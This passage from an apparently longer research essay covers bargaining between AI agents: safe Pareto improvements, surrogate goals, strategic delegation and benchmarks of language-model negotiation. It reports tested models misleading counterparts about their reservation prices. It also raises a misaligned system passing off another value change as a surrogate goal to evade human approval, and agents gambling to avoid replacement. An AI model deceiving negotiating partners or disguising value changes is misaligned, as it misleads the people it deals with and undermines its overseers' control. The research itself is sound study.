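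The countries could instead tell their representatives to choose only between the unarmed options, and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as a war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one. The representatives then face the same strategic choice as before, so they should demand or give way as they would have, but nobody dies if both demand the desert.

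The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement because they leave every principal at least as well off as the old ones, no matter how the representatives would have played. The principals do not have to agree on what is fair or predict who would give way.

The argument assumes first that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does. It assumes second that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Some games can be matched in more than one way, so *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption more carefully, requiring only that play correspond under one of the possible matchings.

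The agents in the compute dispute could use a similar arrangement. If A demands 73.3 and B demands 36, they would divide the pool 70–30 instead of fighting, and each principal would be 10 units better off. But while bargaining, the agents would have to act as if incompatible demands still left them with 60 and 20. If A counted on the 70 units it would actually get, it would never demand only 64, and incompatible demands would become more likely.

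Both sides must also know that A's chance of winning is 0.7. If B were secretly strong and expected 50 units from a fight, a fallback that gave it 30 would leave it worse off than fighting.

### Keeping the incentives the same

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken to show how to improve every outcome without changing the game's incentives. Each player can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player a payoff of 8 and the second a payoff of 0. The second player would never concede by default, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff.

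The players agree to play a separate game with made-up moves, called tokens, and to let its result determine what they do in the real game.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player dares in the token game, the second concedes in the real one, and the first gives it 3 of the 8 units. If both dare, a random draw decides whether both dare in the real game (probability 5/12) or both swerve (probability 7/12), which gives each an average payoff of −2.

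Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged. In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares one time in six in both games. If the players had raised only the payoff for a crash, from −9 to −2, each would dare two times in five, and the chance of a crash would rise from about 3 per cent to 16 per cent.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players commit to destroying some of their own payoff, or sell an outsider a contract that pays out according to the result of the token game. With an outside buyer, safe improvements exist in essentially every game in which one side's gain is not always the other's loss. In tests on randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments between players, found larger improvements than earlier methods did, and found them more often. The tests did not measure whether real agents would accept these improvements.

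A platform could use the same reasoning when it designs rules for other people's agents. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who chooses which of two games others will play. The outsider can sometimes show that one game is better for everybody without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

A principal may still refuse a safe improvement. The result compares the new instructions only with the default, but A's firm has other choices, such as ordering its agent to demand 73.3 whatever happens. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. The two firms may also want different fallbacks. If A's firm insists on a 75–25 division after a clash and B's firm insists on 65–35, their demands are again incompatible.

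### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) addresses both problems by using programs that can read each other's code. In its example game, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting, which takes place only if both choose the same slot.

| What the assistants choose | First principal gets | Second principal gets |
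|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each principal may expect the other's program to give way to a firm demand. If both do, the first submits a program that always chooses slot 1, the second submits one that always chooses slot 2, and no meeting takes place.

A renegotiating program contains an ordinary program as its default and adds these steps:

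1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it does not, run the default against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do to each other.
3. If that outcome is inefficient, look up a proposed replacement that is at least as good for both players.
4. If both programs propose the same replacement, carry it out. Otherwise, do what the default would have done.

Here the defaults would choose slots 1 and 2. If both programs propose slot 3 as the replacement, each principal gets 1 instead of 0. Neither principal loses by being willing to renegotiate, provided the other side does not punish that willingness, because each program behaves exactly like its default unless both agree on an improvement.

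The programs could still propose different replacements, so in a more flexible version each lists a set of acceptable outcomes. They then choose an outcome on both lists that no other shared outcome improves on for both players. Suppose the first player accepts 3 for itself and 1 for the second, or anything worse for both, while the second accepts 1 for the first and 3 for itself, or anything worse for both. The best outcome on both lists gives each player 1. If the second player had also accepted the first's favourite outcome, the first could have got it. By listing the worse outcomes too, the first player protects itself against a rival that insists on its own favourite, and keeps its chance of getting 3.

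Each set can also depend on how the other program chooses its set. Without this, adding 1 and 1 as a safety net could backfire against some rivals, because the rule for choosing from the overlap might pick the safety net when the player would otherwise have got more.

### What the renegotiation theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns each player's worst efficient payoff, the least it gets in any outcome that can't be improved for both sides. In the scheduling game this is 1 for each player. Whatever program a player is considering, it does at least as well if it is also willing to renegotiate to outcomes that give each player at least its worst efficient payoff and give the other side no more than it needs to reach that level. If both are willing to do this, each is sure to get at least its worst efficient payoff.

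The offer is limited to avoid rewarding aggression. If a player accepted outcomes more generous to its rival, the rival would have a reason to refuse everything else.

The result requires several conditions, some of which appear in Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*:

- Both players know all the payoffs, and each can see that the other's commitments are binding.
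- They commit independently, and neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.
- Each is certain that the other will not bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate or has added these fallback outcomes.
- Adding outcomes that are at least as good for both must not lead the selection rule to pick something worse for either.
- A player that is indifferent between a larger and a smaller set chooses the larger one.

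The condition about not bargaining harder is the most doubtful. In an *Update for readers* added to the online version of that article, Macé and colleagues accept Lukas Finnveden's objection that a rival has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively, because the fallback is available to any renegotiating program. They suggest offering the fallback only to rivals that do not renegotiate more aggressively, but were not very confident that this would work. In an April 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni writes that this fix seems straightforward but still needs a formal check.

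Even if the repair works, the theorem's guarantee does not rule out the fight over demands of 73.3 and 36 in the compute dispute. Every full division of the pool is efficient, including those that give A or B nothing, so each agent's worst efficient payoff is 0. A fight is worth more than that to both agents, 60 to A and 20 to B.

The guarantee becomes useful when fighting is worse than complete surrender. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by 90 units instead of 10, a fight would be worth −20 to A and −60 to B, and the guarantee would raise both to 0. Macé and colleagues emphasise such cases, including mutual destruction, which both sides would yield to any demand to avoid. They also describe a war over 100 units of territory in which fighting reduces each side's payoff by 50. If the sides are evenly matched and the winner keeps the territory, war is worth 0 to each, equal to the theorem's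 guarantee.

The guarantee would be stronger if extreme splits were ruled out in advance. Suppose a court would enforce only the Nash and egalitarian divisions, or an outcome that gave both sides less. A's worst efficient payoff would then be 64 and B's would be 26.7. If their demands were incompatible, A and B could take those amounts and leave 9.3 units unused, whereas a fight would use up 20. But both firms would first have to accept the restriction.

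Agents can also agree to more than the theorem guarantees. In DiGiovanni's example, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor system. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both programs renegotiate, they can keep the same demands but agree to struggle for control without the device if negotiation fails. They might also simulate the struggle and accept the result.

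### Higher demands behind a safety net

An agent may demand more if it knows that failure will do less damage, just as insured drivers may take more risks. DiGiovanni considers two standards that would rule this out. The first is that an agent makes the same demands whether or not its rival takes part in the arrangement. The second, which is stricter, is that it makes the demands it would have made had it known from the start that its rival would not take part.

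An agent can meet the weaker standard and fail the stricter one. For example, it might demand 60 units from everyone instead of 50 because it expects most rivals to accept a safety net. The principal can also cause this problem. A's firm might tell its agent to ignore the 70–30 fallback but, because the firm itself knows about the fallback, choose an agent that follows the Nash rule. Rivals that do not use the arrangement would then face a higher demand and more fights.

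The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists three obstacles to acceptance: higher demands, disagreement over which improvement to use, and the possibility that an agent will opt out to signal that it is aggressive.

### Surrogate goals

To give threats a harmless target, a principal can make its agent care about something the principal does not value, called a surrogate goal. The principal also makes the agent respond to threats against the surrogate goal as the agent would to threats against what the principal does value.

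Suppose B threatens to sabotage A unless A pays 15 units. The sabotage would cost A 30 units and B 10, and A gives in to such threats 60 per cent of the time. A's firm now makes A care about a worthless archive file, which B could delete at a cost of 9 units.

| | Threat of sabotage | Threat to the file |
|---|---|---|
| **B's average gain** | 5 | 5.4 |
| **Average loss to A's firm** | 21 | 9 |

B does slightly better by threatening the file. A's agent pays as often as before, but when it refuses, the firm loses only a file it never wanted.

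B will switch targets only if it believes that A cares about the file. With these numbers, A must give in to threats against the file at least 58 per cent of the time, or B will go back to sabotage. A's firm would prefer an agent that pretended to care about the file but never paid to save it, so B has reason to doubt A.

The firm could make the switch more attractive by choosing a file that B can delete for only 5 units. B would then switch if it expected A to give in at least half the time. But B's average gain from a threat would rise from 5 to 7, which might encourage more threats. A rival that would lose 25 units by carrying out sabotage would not normally threaten A, because it would lose an average of 1 unit per threat. It might start if it could instead threaten to delete a file for 5. Each rival that might attack the surrogate target must therefore lose only slightly less by attacking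 it than by attacking the real one.

DiGiovanni's agenda states the same requirement in terms of how the target responds to threats. The target should be as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would take the threatener slightly more resources to carry out. An agent could follow this policy in bargaining without changing its goals more generally.

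The order in which A's firm sets its demands and adds the surrogate goal may matter too. If the demands come first, whoever chooses them has no stake in the file and could be recklessly firm. Adding the goal first leaves the choice to an agent that minds losing the file. It might also make verification easier, because B could check the agent's goal instead of predicting its response to every possible threat, though DiGiovanni treats this advantage as an open question. Fine-tuning could give a language model such a goal, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might let others confirm it.

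### What to do before agents are deployed

Research on how language models handle these ideas is at an early stage. DiGiovanni's agenda reports an informal impression that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material. The agenda proposes testing whether models recommend irreversible demands without considering safer alternatives, misjudge whether an arrangement would benefit everyone, or reject one because they misunderstand the other side's incentives. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a workflow for building them. A model that explains surrogate goals correctly might still abandon one under pressure, so developers would also need to test how it responds to threats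 against both targets.

Developers could also rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval is a sensible protection against misalignment, but it could prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when nobody is available to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for that case. The exception would need careful limits, since a misaligned system could try to pass off some other change as a surrogate goal.

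Developers could prevent the clash itself by agreeing with each other beforehand. stefan.torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that developers are better placed to coordinate than the systems they later build. They could build separate but compatible systems, or a single joint one. In the compute dispute, the two firms could choose one fairness rule and one fallback before either knows which will be stronger. Once A's firm knows that the Nash rule gives it 9.3 more units than the egalitarian rule, it has a reason to hold out for the Nash rule.

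## Delegating a negotiation to an agent

The agents in these examples have mostly wanted what their firms want, but a firm may do better with an agent that doesn't. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator often gains from being unable to give way, and that using an agent is one way to arrange this. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer's side, but the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised only $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

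The board's limit works because nobody can change it in time. A principal can also choose an agent with different incentives. Schelling observed that a driver settling out of court cannot threaten to sue as convincingly as an insurance company can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

### Choosing a tougher delegate

In the compute dispute, let A again have a 0.7 chance of winning, so the range runs from 60 to 80 units and its midpoint is 70. A's firm now builds an agent that ignores the 10 units the firm would lose by fighting. A fight is worth 70 to this agent but 60 to the firm. The range shrinks to between 70 and 80, and the midpoint rises to 75. The firm gets 5 more units because its agent overestimates what a fight is worth to the firm.

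B's firm can do the same. If both agents ignore the cost of fighting, they will both accept only a 70–30 split, and neither firm has gained anything. Suppose the firms instead build tough agents, which ignore the cost and also value winning at an extra 10 units. A fight is then worth 0.7 × 110 = 77 to A's agent and 0.3 × 110 = 33 to B's, so no split of 100 satisfies both. The table gives the units each firm expects, with A's first.

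| | B's agent shares its firm's aims | B's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent shares its firm's aims** | 70, 30 | 63.5, 36.5 |
| **A's agent is tough** | 78.5, 21.5 | 60, 20 |

This is Chicken again, played by the firms before their agents meet. Each firm wants to send a tough agent if the other does not. In the mixed equilibrium, two tough agents meet and fight in 58 per cent of disputes.

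*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent, perhaps because they could not react in anger during the game. It also cites work linking delegation to selfishness and cheating. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a finding by Imas and co-authors that delegated outcomes vary substantially between principals.

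### What the other side has to see

A tough agent helps its firm only if the other side knows it is tough. Suppose B makes one final offer and thinks that A's agent will probably accept 60 units, so it offers 60. If A's agent has secret instructions to ignore the cost of fighting, it refuses. A's firm then expects 60 from the fight, the same as it would have got by accepting, and B's firm gets 20 instead of 40. If B had seen the agent's instructions, it would have offered 70. Announcing them would not be enough, since the announcement would be cheap talk.

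Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, any efficient outcome of a game can become the only equilibrium free of empty threats.

Secret contracts are much weaker. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved that they leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game unchanged if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing an agent, and if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. This is because B cannot respond to a contract it doesn't see, so A's firm gains nothing by making its agent act differently from how the firm itself would.

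Katz added that these conditions usually fail, and that terms meant only to manage an agent can commit it as a side effect. For example, A's firm might score its agent on units won because they are easy to count, while another department pays for any fight. If B knows that firms commonly train agents this way, it can expect A's agent to be tough without seeing its instructions.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found another way for secret contracts to work. In their example, a proposer chooses between keeping $5 and offering $1, or keeping $1 and offering $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder playing for itself would accept the $1, but it can do better by hiring a delegate who earns a fee only by refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. The proposer sees the hiring but not the contract, and prefers the generous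 offer if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the delegate has this contract. Koçkesen and Ok argue that it should be sure, since nobody would pay a delegate to accept an offer they could have accepted themselves. This is consistent with Katz's theorem, because the threat to refuse the $1 was already part of a Nash equilibrium without a delegate, and hiring one makes it credible.

The inference is much less convincing for AI agents. Firms use them to save time and staff, so sending one reveals little about its instructions. People do not reliably draw the inference either. In an experiment with a similar game, *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) found that responders who used a delegate with unseen instructions got a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept tough offers. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) concludes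 that the benefit of unseen delegation depends partly on whether the game repeats and on the chance that the other side finds out.

Public instructions can also fail to commit an agent if the principal can secretly change them. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, showed that public contracts can sometimes commit an agent even when the parties can renegotiate them in secret, depending on the game. Bester and Sákovics, in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, study a seller's intermediary who can interrupt talks with a buyer to renegotiate its own contract. Because renegotiating takes time, the original contract still partly commits the intermediary.

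A firm that can rewrite its agent's prompt between two offers faces almost no such delay. B therefore needs to know who can change A's instructions and whether B would notice a change. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that powerful AI systems might solve this problem by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

### What a tough delegate costs when strength is private

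The advantage of a tough agent can disappear when A does not know how strong B is. In the earlier final-offer example, let s be the chance that B is strong. A's firm expects 80 − 50s units from the low offer of 20 and keeps 50 with the safe offer of 50. A fight with a strong B is worth 30 units to the firm, but an agent that ignores the cost of fighting values it at 40.

The low offer is therefore worth 80 − 40s to the agent. The firm would stop making it once s reached 0.6, but the agent continues until s reaches 0.75. At s = 0.7, the low offer is worth 45 units to the firm and 52 to the agent, so the agent makes it. The two sides then fight seven times in ten. On average, A's firm loses 5 units and B's firm loses 9 compared with the safe offer.

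A fixed limit can do more damage than skewed incentives. Suppose A's firm visibly forbids its agent from accepting less than 70 units. When both sides know that B is weak, the limit raises the midpoint to 75, just as ignoring the cost of fighting does. But the agent can no longer offer 50 to a B that is probably strong. The table shows what A's firm expects from each kind of agent.

| Situation | Agent shares its firm's aims | Agent ignores the cost of fighting | Agent must get at least 70 |
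|---|---|---|---|
| B is known to be weak; they settle at the midpoint | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| A makes a final offer, s = 0.5 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| A makes a final offer, s = 0.7 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| A makes a final offer, s = 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 35 |

### Leaders who gain from war

Governments raise the same problem, because a leader who decides whether to go to war may gain more from it, or lose less, than the citizens do. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, measure a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what is at risk. A ratio of 1 means no bias. If both leaders are unbiased and can make binding treaties, some payment always prevents war. If the bias is large enough, no payment prevents war, even if both sides know everything about each other.

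In one example, two evenly matched countries each have wealth of 100. A war would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, and a leader with a bias of 3 would demand at least 10 to stay at peace. Citizens whose neighbour has an unbiased leader therefore do best with a leader whose bias is 3. If both countries choose such leaders, they go to war.

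Uncertainty makes this choice riskier. Suppose the winner might take 60 instead of 40. With 60 at stake, the leader with a bias of 3 would demand 16.7, more than the other country would pay, and war would follow. A leader with a bias of 2 would always settle, but would get only 5 with 40 at stake. On these figures, citizens prefer the more biased leader when the stake is more than 80 per cent likely to be 40, and so accept up to a one-in-five chance of war. Jackson and Morelli conclude that the possibility of payments and enforceable treaties can lead to war by giving countries a reason to choose biased leaders.

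Later models give similar results. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* (Krainin and Slinkman, 2017) models leaders who stay in office for a long time and finds that a country able to choose its leader always picks one biased towards war. In *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021), bias affects the scope for peace by changing what a state expects from fighting.

Bias can also develop during a war. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) analyse leaders who know more than their citizens about a foreign intervention. Citizens can discourage reckless wars by removing leaders who lose them, but a leader who is already losing then has little to fear from fighting on. Suppose A is losing a fight and could spend another 10 units for a 5 per cent chance of winning 100. A's firm would expect to lose 5 units by continuing. But if the firm will replace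 A unless it wins, and A wants to avoid replacement, A would continue anyway.

The arithmetic of bias applies to AI agents too, because it depends only on how the decision-maker weighs gains and losses. A leader may be biased because they keep some of the spoils or fear losing office, whereas an AI agent's bias is more likely to come from how its developer trained, scored or instructed it. That should make the bias easier to correct once the principal has found it. A's firm can deduct the cost of fighting from its agent's score, which citizens cannot do to a president. But rivals may find an AI agent's bias harder to see than that of a leader with a long public record. The comparison with leaders who gamble to stay in office is more speculative, because it requires an agent that cares about being replaced, or a selection process that favours agents that behave as if they do.

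### How an aligned agent can start an unwanted fight

A's firm may choose a biased agent knowing that it will sometimes fight. In *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni worry about fights that no principal would have chosen, between agents that are all trying to do what their principals want (AI researchers call this intent alignment). Such a fight happens only if the agents lack some ability needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their principals want, and consulting the principals also fails to prevent it.

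An agent may be unable to prove its strength or make conditional commitments because of an early design decision. Suppose A's developer builds a system without these abilities and then gives it control of resources that A and B later dispute. Both firms and both agents may want to settle, but it may be too late to add the missing abilities.

An agent that misreads its principal's preferences can end up in a fight even if it has every ability it needs. At s = 0.7, for example, an agent might fully share its firm's aims but think a fight would cost the firm 2 units instead of 10. It then values the low offer at 50.6, makes that offer, and usually ends up in a fight. The agent may also misjudge how its principal would want to bargain, such as whether to commit early or which idea of fairness to insist on. Many principals will never have thought about this, so if asked in a hurry, they may give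 an answer they wouldn't stand by.

An unsure agent should ask its principal before doing anything irreversible. But a dispute between fast agents may be over before anyone replies, or an attack may have cut off the people in charge. AI advice may also have changed the principal's judgement. Clifton and co-authors therefore define an unendorsed conflict as one the principal would not have approved on reflection when it deployed the agent, even if it approves during the conflict.

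### Whether alignment makes work on conflict redundant

The opposing view is that successful alignment would prevent all these failures. A capable agent that wants to serve its principal has strong reason to learn how bad the principal thinks a fight would be, and to check with the principal before starting one. If training makes an agent spiteful against its developer's wishes, that is an ordinary alignment failure. Aligned AI assistants could also study bargaining much faster than people can now. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, accept that if alignment were both sufficient and necessary for preventing unendorsed conflict, separate technical work to prevent it would be redundant.

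One reply is that sharing a principal's values does not settle a dispute with someone else. stefan.torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an analogy. Both governments would have considered nuclear war a catastrophe, yet they came close to it. The two leaders did settle, however, and human error contributed to the danger.

Torges also doubts that the parties can leave the problem to more capable AI systems. Two systems with different ideas of a fair division would also have to bargain over which idea to use, since each idea favours one of them. Aligned agents might inherit such differences from their principals. In a study that Torges cites, average offers in a game about dividing money were usually 42 to 48 per cent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. Torges accepts that two systems might find a compromise that both consider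 reasonable, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* makes the stronger claim that agents serving different people will act on their conflicting wishes too quickly for human institutions to intervene. Speed alone does not establish that they will fight, because agents that can fight in milliseconds can settle just as quickly. Supporting the claim also requires explaining why they would fail to settle, which leads back to the causes of conflict on the checklist.

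Work on conflict may also help if alignment fails. A developer can remove one source of spite by not rewarding agents for beating each other, even without knowing exactly which goals the agents will acquire. Clifton and co-authors consider broad changes like this more promising for misaligned systems than detailed bargaining rules.

These replies show that alignment might not be enough, but they don't establish how often it would fall short. Clifton and colleagues say the real disagreement is about likelihoods, and they concede that alignment research may still be the better way to reduce conflict. They also recommend leaving to future AI assistants the questions those assistants could answer in time. The best case for doing separate work now is therefore to inform decisions that developers will make before such assistants exist, especially commitments and designs that are hard to reverse.

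### What the principal has to decide

A firm sending an agent to negotiate must decide what the agent may reveal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) summarises the duties of a human agent under American law, which include loyalty, staying within its authority and keeping the principal's confidences. An agent that closes every deal could still breach all of these duties. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that a buyer's agent may weaken the buyer's bargaining position by answering frankly when a seller asks about flexibility on price.

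Disclosure is sometimes better than secrecy, however. A's firm should keep its own minimum of 60 units private, but it needs B to see any instruction to hold out for more. If B cannot see that instruction, the firm risks extra fights without improving its bargaining position. Visible instructions can also hurt the firm. If they allow the agent to accept 60 and B makes the final offer, B will offer no more than 60. Surrogate goals require disclosure too, since they divert threats only if rivals know about them.

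The principal must next decide which limits to set. In *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, a seller's contract with an intermediary should both give the intermediary proper incentives and gain an advantage over the buyer. In the compute dispute, a minimum of 70 units earns 5 extra when B is known to be weak and loses 15 when B is 90 per cent likely to be strong. A firm could therefore reserve the minimum for disputes where it already knows its rival's strength. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports such selective delegation, finding that delegating particular types of problem can be rational even when the agent's values differ moderately from the principal's, provided that the agent's better judgement or wider reach makes up for the difference.

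The firm must also decide when the agent has to ask permission. Requiring approval for concessions can strengthen A's position, because B then faces something like Schelling's absent board, but it also makes deadlock more likely if the firm is hard to reach. Requiring approval for a fight weakens A's position, because B then knows that the decision belongs to a firm that would lose 10 units by fighting. The midpoint therefore falls from 75 back to 70. But the requirement also saves the firm 5 units when s is 0.7 and its agent would otherwise gamble, so the firm breaks even if the two situations are equally common.

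A narrower rule would avoid most of this trade-off. The firm and its agent disagree only when s is between 0.6 and 0.75, so the agent could ask the firm before making a low offer in that range and act alone otherwise. In this example the rule doesn't reduce bargaining power, but it works only if the agent reports its estimate honestly and the firm answers in time for the agent to make an offer.

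## Testing how language models bargain with private information

A firm that sends a language model to negotiate needs to know how the model bargains, because it may not play an equilibrium strategy. Researchers test how models bargain by giving two of them private values for a good, letting them haggle, and comparing the outcome with a calculated benchmark.

### How to build a test

1. Draw each side's private value at random. This is usually a reservation price, meaning the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. If the two ranges overlap, some pairs have nothing to gain from trading, and the test can show whether agents know when to walk away.
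2. Vary who knows what while keeping the values the same, so that any change in the results comes from the information.
3. Fix the protocol, including who moves first, how many rounds there are and what happens without a deal. The protocol must also make clear which offers are binding. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had models make and accept offers through software commands and send chat messages separately, so a program could score every negotiation.
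4. Work out what rational agents would do in that exact game. A change in who makes the last offer can reverse the prediction.

In the bargaining tests described here, each side hides its values or costs, and both sides keep what they had if the negotiation fails. The tests resemble the easier version of the compute dispute, in which B hides only its costs. None of them covers the harder version, in which B hides its strength.

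### Why an equal split is the wrong benchmark

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over groceries in a version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's double auction with up to six rounds. Both sides send a message with each price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's reservation price is between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00.

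Suppose the seller will accept no less than $2.00 and the buyer will pay no more than $3.00. An equal split puts the price at $2.50, which is the Nash bargaining solution when both sides know both limits. If the limits are private, setting the price halfway between the limits each side appears to have would reward exaggeration. A buyer that convinced the seller its limit was $2.10 would pay only $2.05.

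In one equilibrium, both sides name $2.10 whatever their values are. A buyer that bid less would lose the deal, and one that bid more would pay more. In this example the buyer then gains 90 cents and the seller 10. Over many random draws, each side still averages half of the gain, so an average near 50 per cent cannot distinguish equal splitting from this equilibrium. A tester has to look at how prices vary with the values in individual trials.

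Miceli-Barone and colleagues use the equal split as a descriptive reference point and say that it is not the equilibrium of their game. Their two price ranges never overlap, so a deal is always worthwhile, and every trade would go through at a fixed price of $2.10. The design therefore does not test the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

### When only one side knows both values

The researchers tested five models, each bargaining against a copy of itself. They ran 80 trials under each of four conditions: both sides knew both values, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each side knew only its own. A side that didn't know the other's value still knew the range it came from. The models reached a deal in 97.5 to 100 per cent of trials in every condition.

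The table gives average shares of the available gain in per cent, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, neither informed | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 53 | 70 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 52 | 69 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 49 | 66 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 44 | 59 | 67 |
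| Qwen3.5-9B | 56 | 40 | 58 | 64 |

The uninformed side got more than half of the gain in every case. Miceli-Barone and colleagues contrast this with earlier theory, in which the informed side takes most of the gain, but note that the theoretical models use somewhat different protocols.

The result is not an equilibrium of their own game either. If only the buyer knows both values, a buyer with a limit of $3.00 can always bargain as if its limit were $2.10, and the seller cannot tell the difference. If every buyer is sure of a deal, no buyer needs to pay more than $2.10 on average. At that price the seller averages half of the gain. Sellers that got 62 to 68 per cent, with almost no failed deals, must have faced buyers that paid more than they had to.

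The offers suggest how uninformed agents finished ahead despite making larger concessions after their opening bids. These agents opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit in 66 to 71 per cent of trials, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when both sides were informed. Their ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position, much as Schelling's buying agent benefits from a board it cannot reach. Informed agents facing uninformed ones opened less aggressively than when both sides were informed, and their final offers were less favourable to themselves by 13 to 21 per cent of the available gain.

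Persuasion explains only part of the effect. When the researchers removed the messages and let GPT-5.2 see only prices, an uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, but an uninformed seller's hardly changed. The effect may also depend on the model, since Qwen3-8B, which is older and smaller, did not show it.

### Honesty that bought nothing and deception that didn't either

Another model, GPT-5.2, read the transcripts and rated how honest each informed agent was about its reservation price. On the rating scale, 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, 2 is withholding information without lying, and 4 is full candour. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about a dollar above its real one. Uninformed agents were slightly trusting, averaging 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale for credulity.

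The informed agents misled their counterparts and still got the smaller share, so a firm could not defend the deception as good bargaining. The five models differed mainly in honesty. Their average gains were nearly identical, at about half of what was available, because copies of the same model bargaining with each other must average about half if they almost always agree.

### Bargaining against a known equilibrium

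*Used Car Salesbots?* compares its results with a reference point, whereas *When LLM Agents Negotiate* calculates a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In the latter's game, a seller makes goods for 30 each and a buyer resells them for 60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal. The prompts for the nine models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, included the payoff formulas and the odds of each demand level, but not the equilibrium strategy.

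In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, the models agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and realised 95.4 per cent of the possible gain before discounting for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. After discounting, they kept only 66 per cent of the possible gain, while equilibrium play would have kept 96 per cent. That loss depends on the researchers' discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 per round, although in practice a round between two programs takes seconds.

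The models' division of the gain shifted with the bargainers' relative patience in the direction the equilibrium predicts, but only about two fifths as far. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40 per cent of the gain, compared with about 13 per cent in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in equilibrium.

The models' moves also showed only a partial grasp of the game. High-demand buyers sometimes posed as low-demand ones, as the theory predicts, but they did so least often when they were impatient, which is when they have the most reason to in equilibrium. Sellers that made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, midway between the two demand levels, whereas in equilibrium they would have made an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts.

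Model tier mattered most for avoiding losses. The cheapest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6 per cent and the top tier never. Nearly all of these failures came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering.

How buyers and sellers split the gains depended on the model's provider. When a model bargained against itself, buyers got 40 per cent on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's.

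The patience written into the prompt affected the division more than any other factor tested. It accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation, but all the factors together explained only 15 per cent of the total. With a true discount factor of 0.9, five of the nine models did better as buyers when the prompt described them as less patient than their firm really was. Rubinstein's model would suggest the opposite, since patience is an advantage there.

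### When no deal is the right outcome

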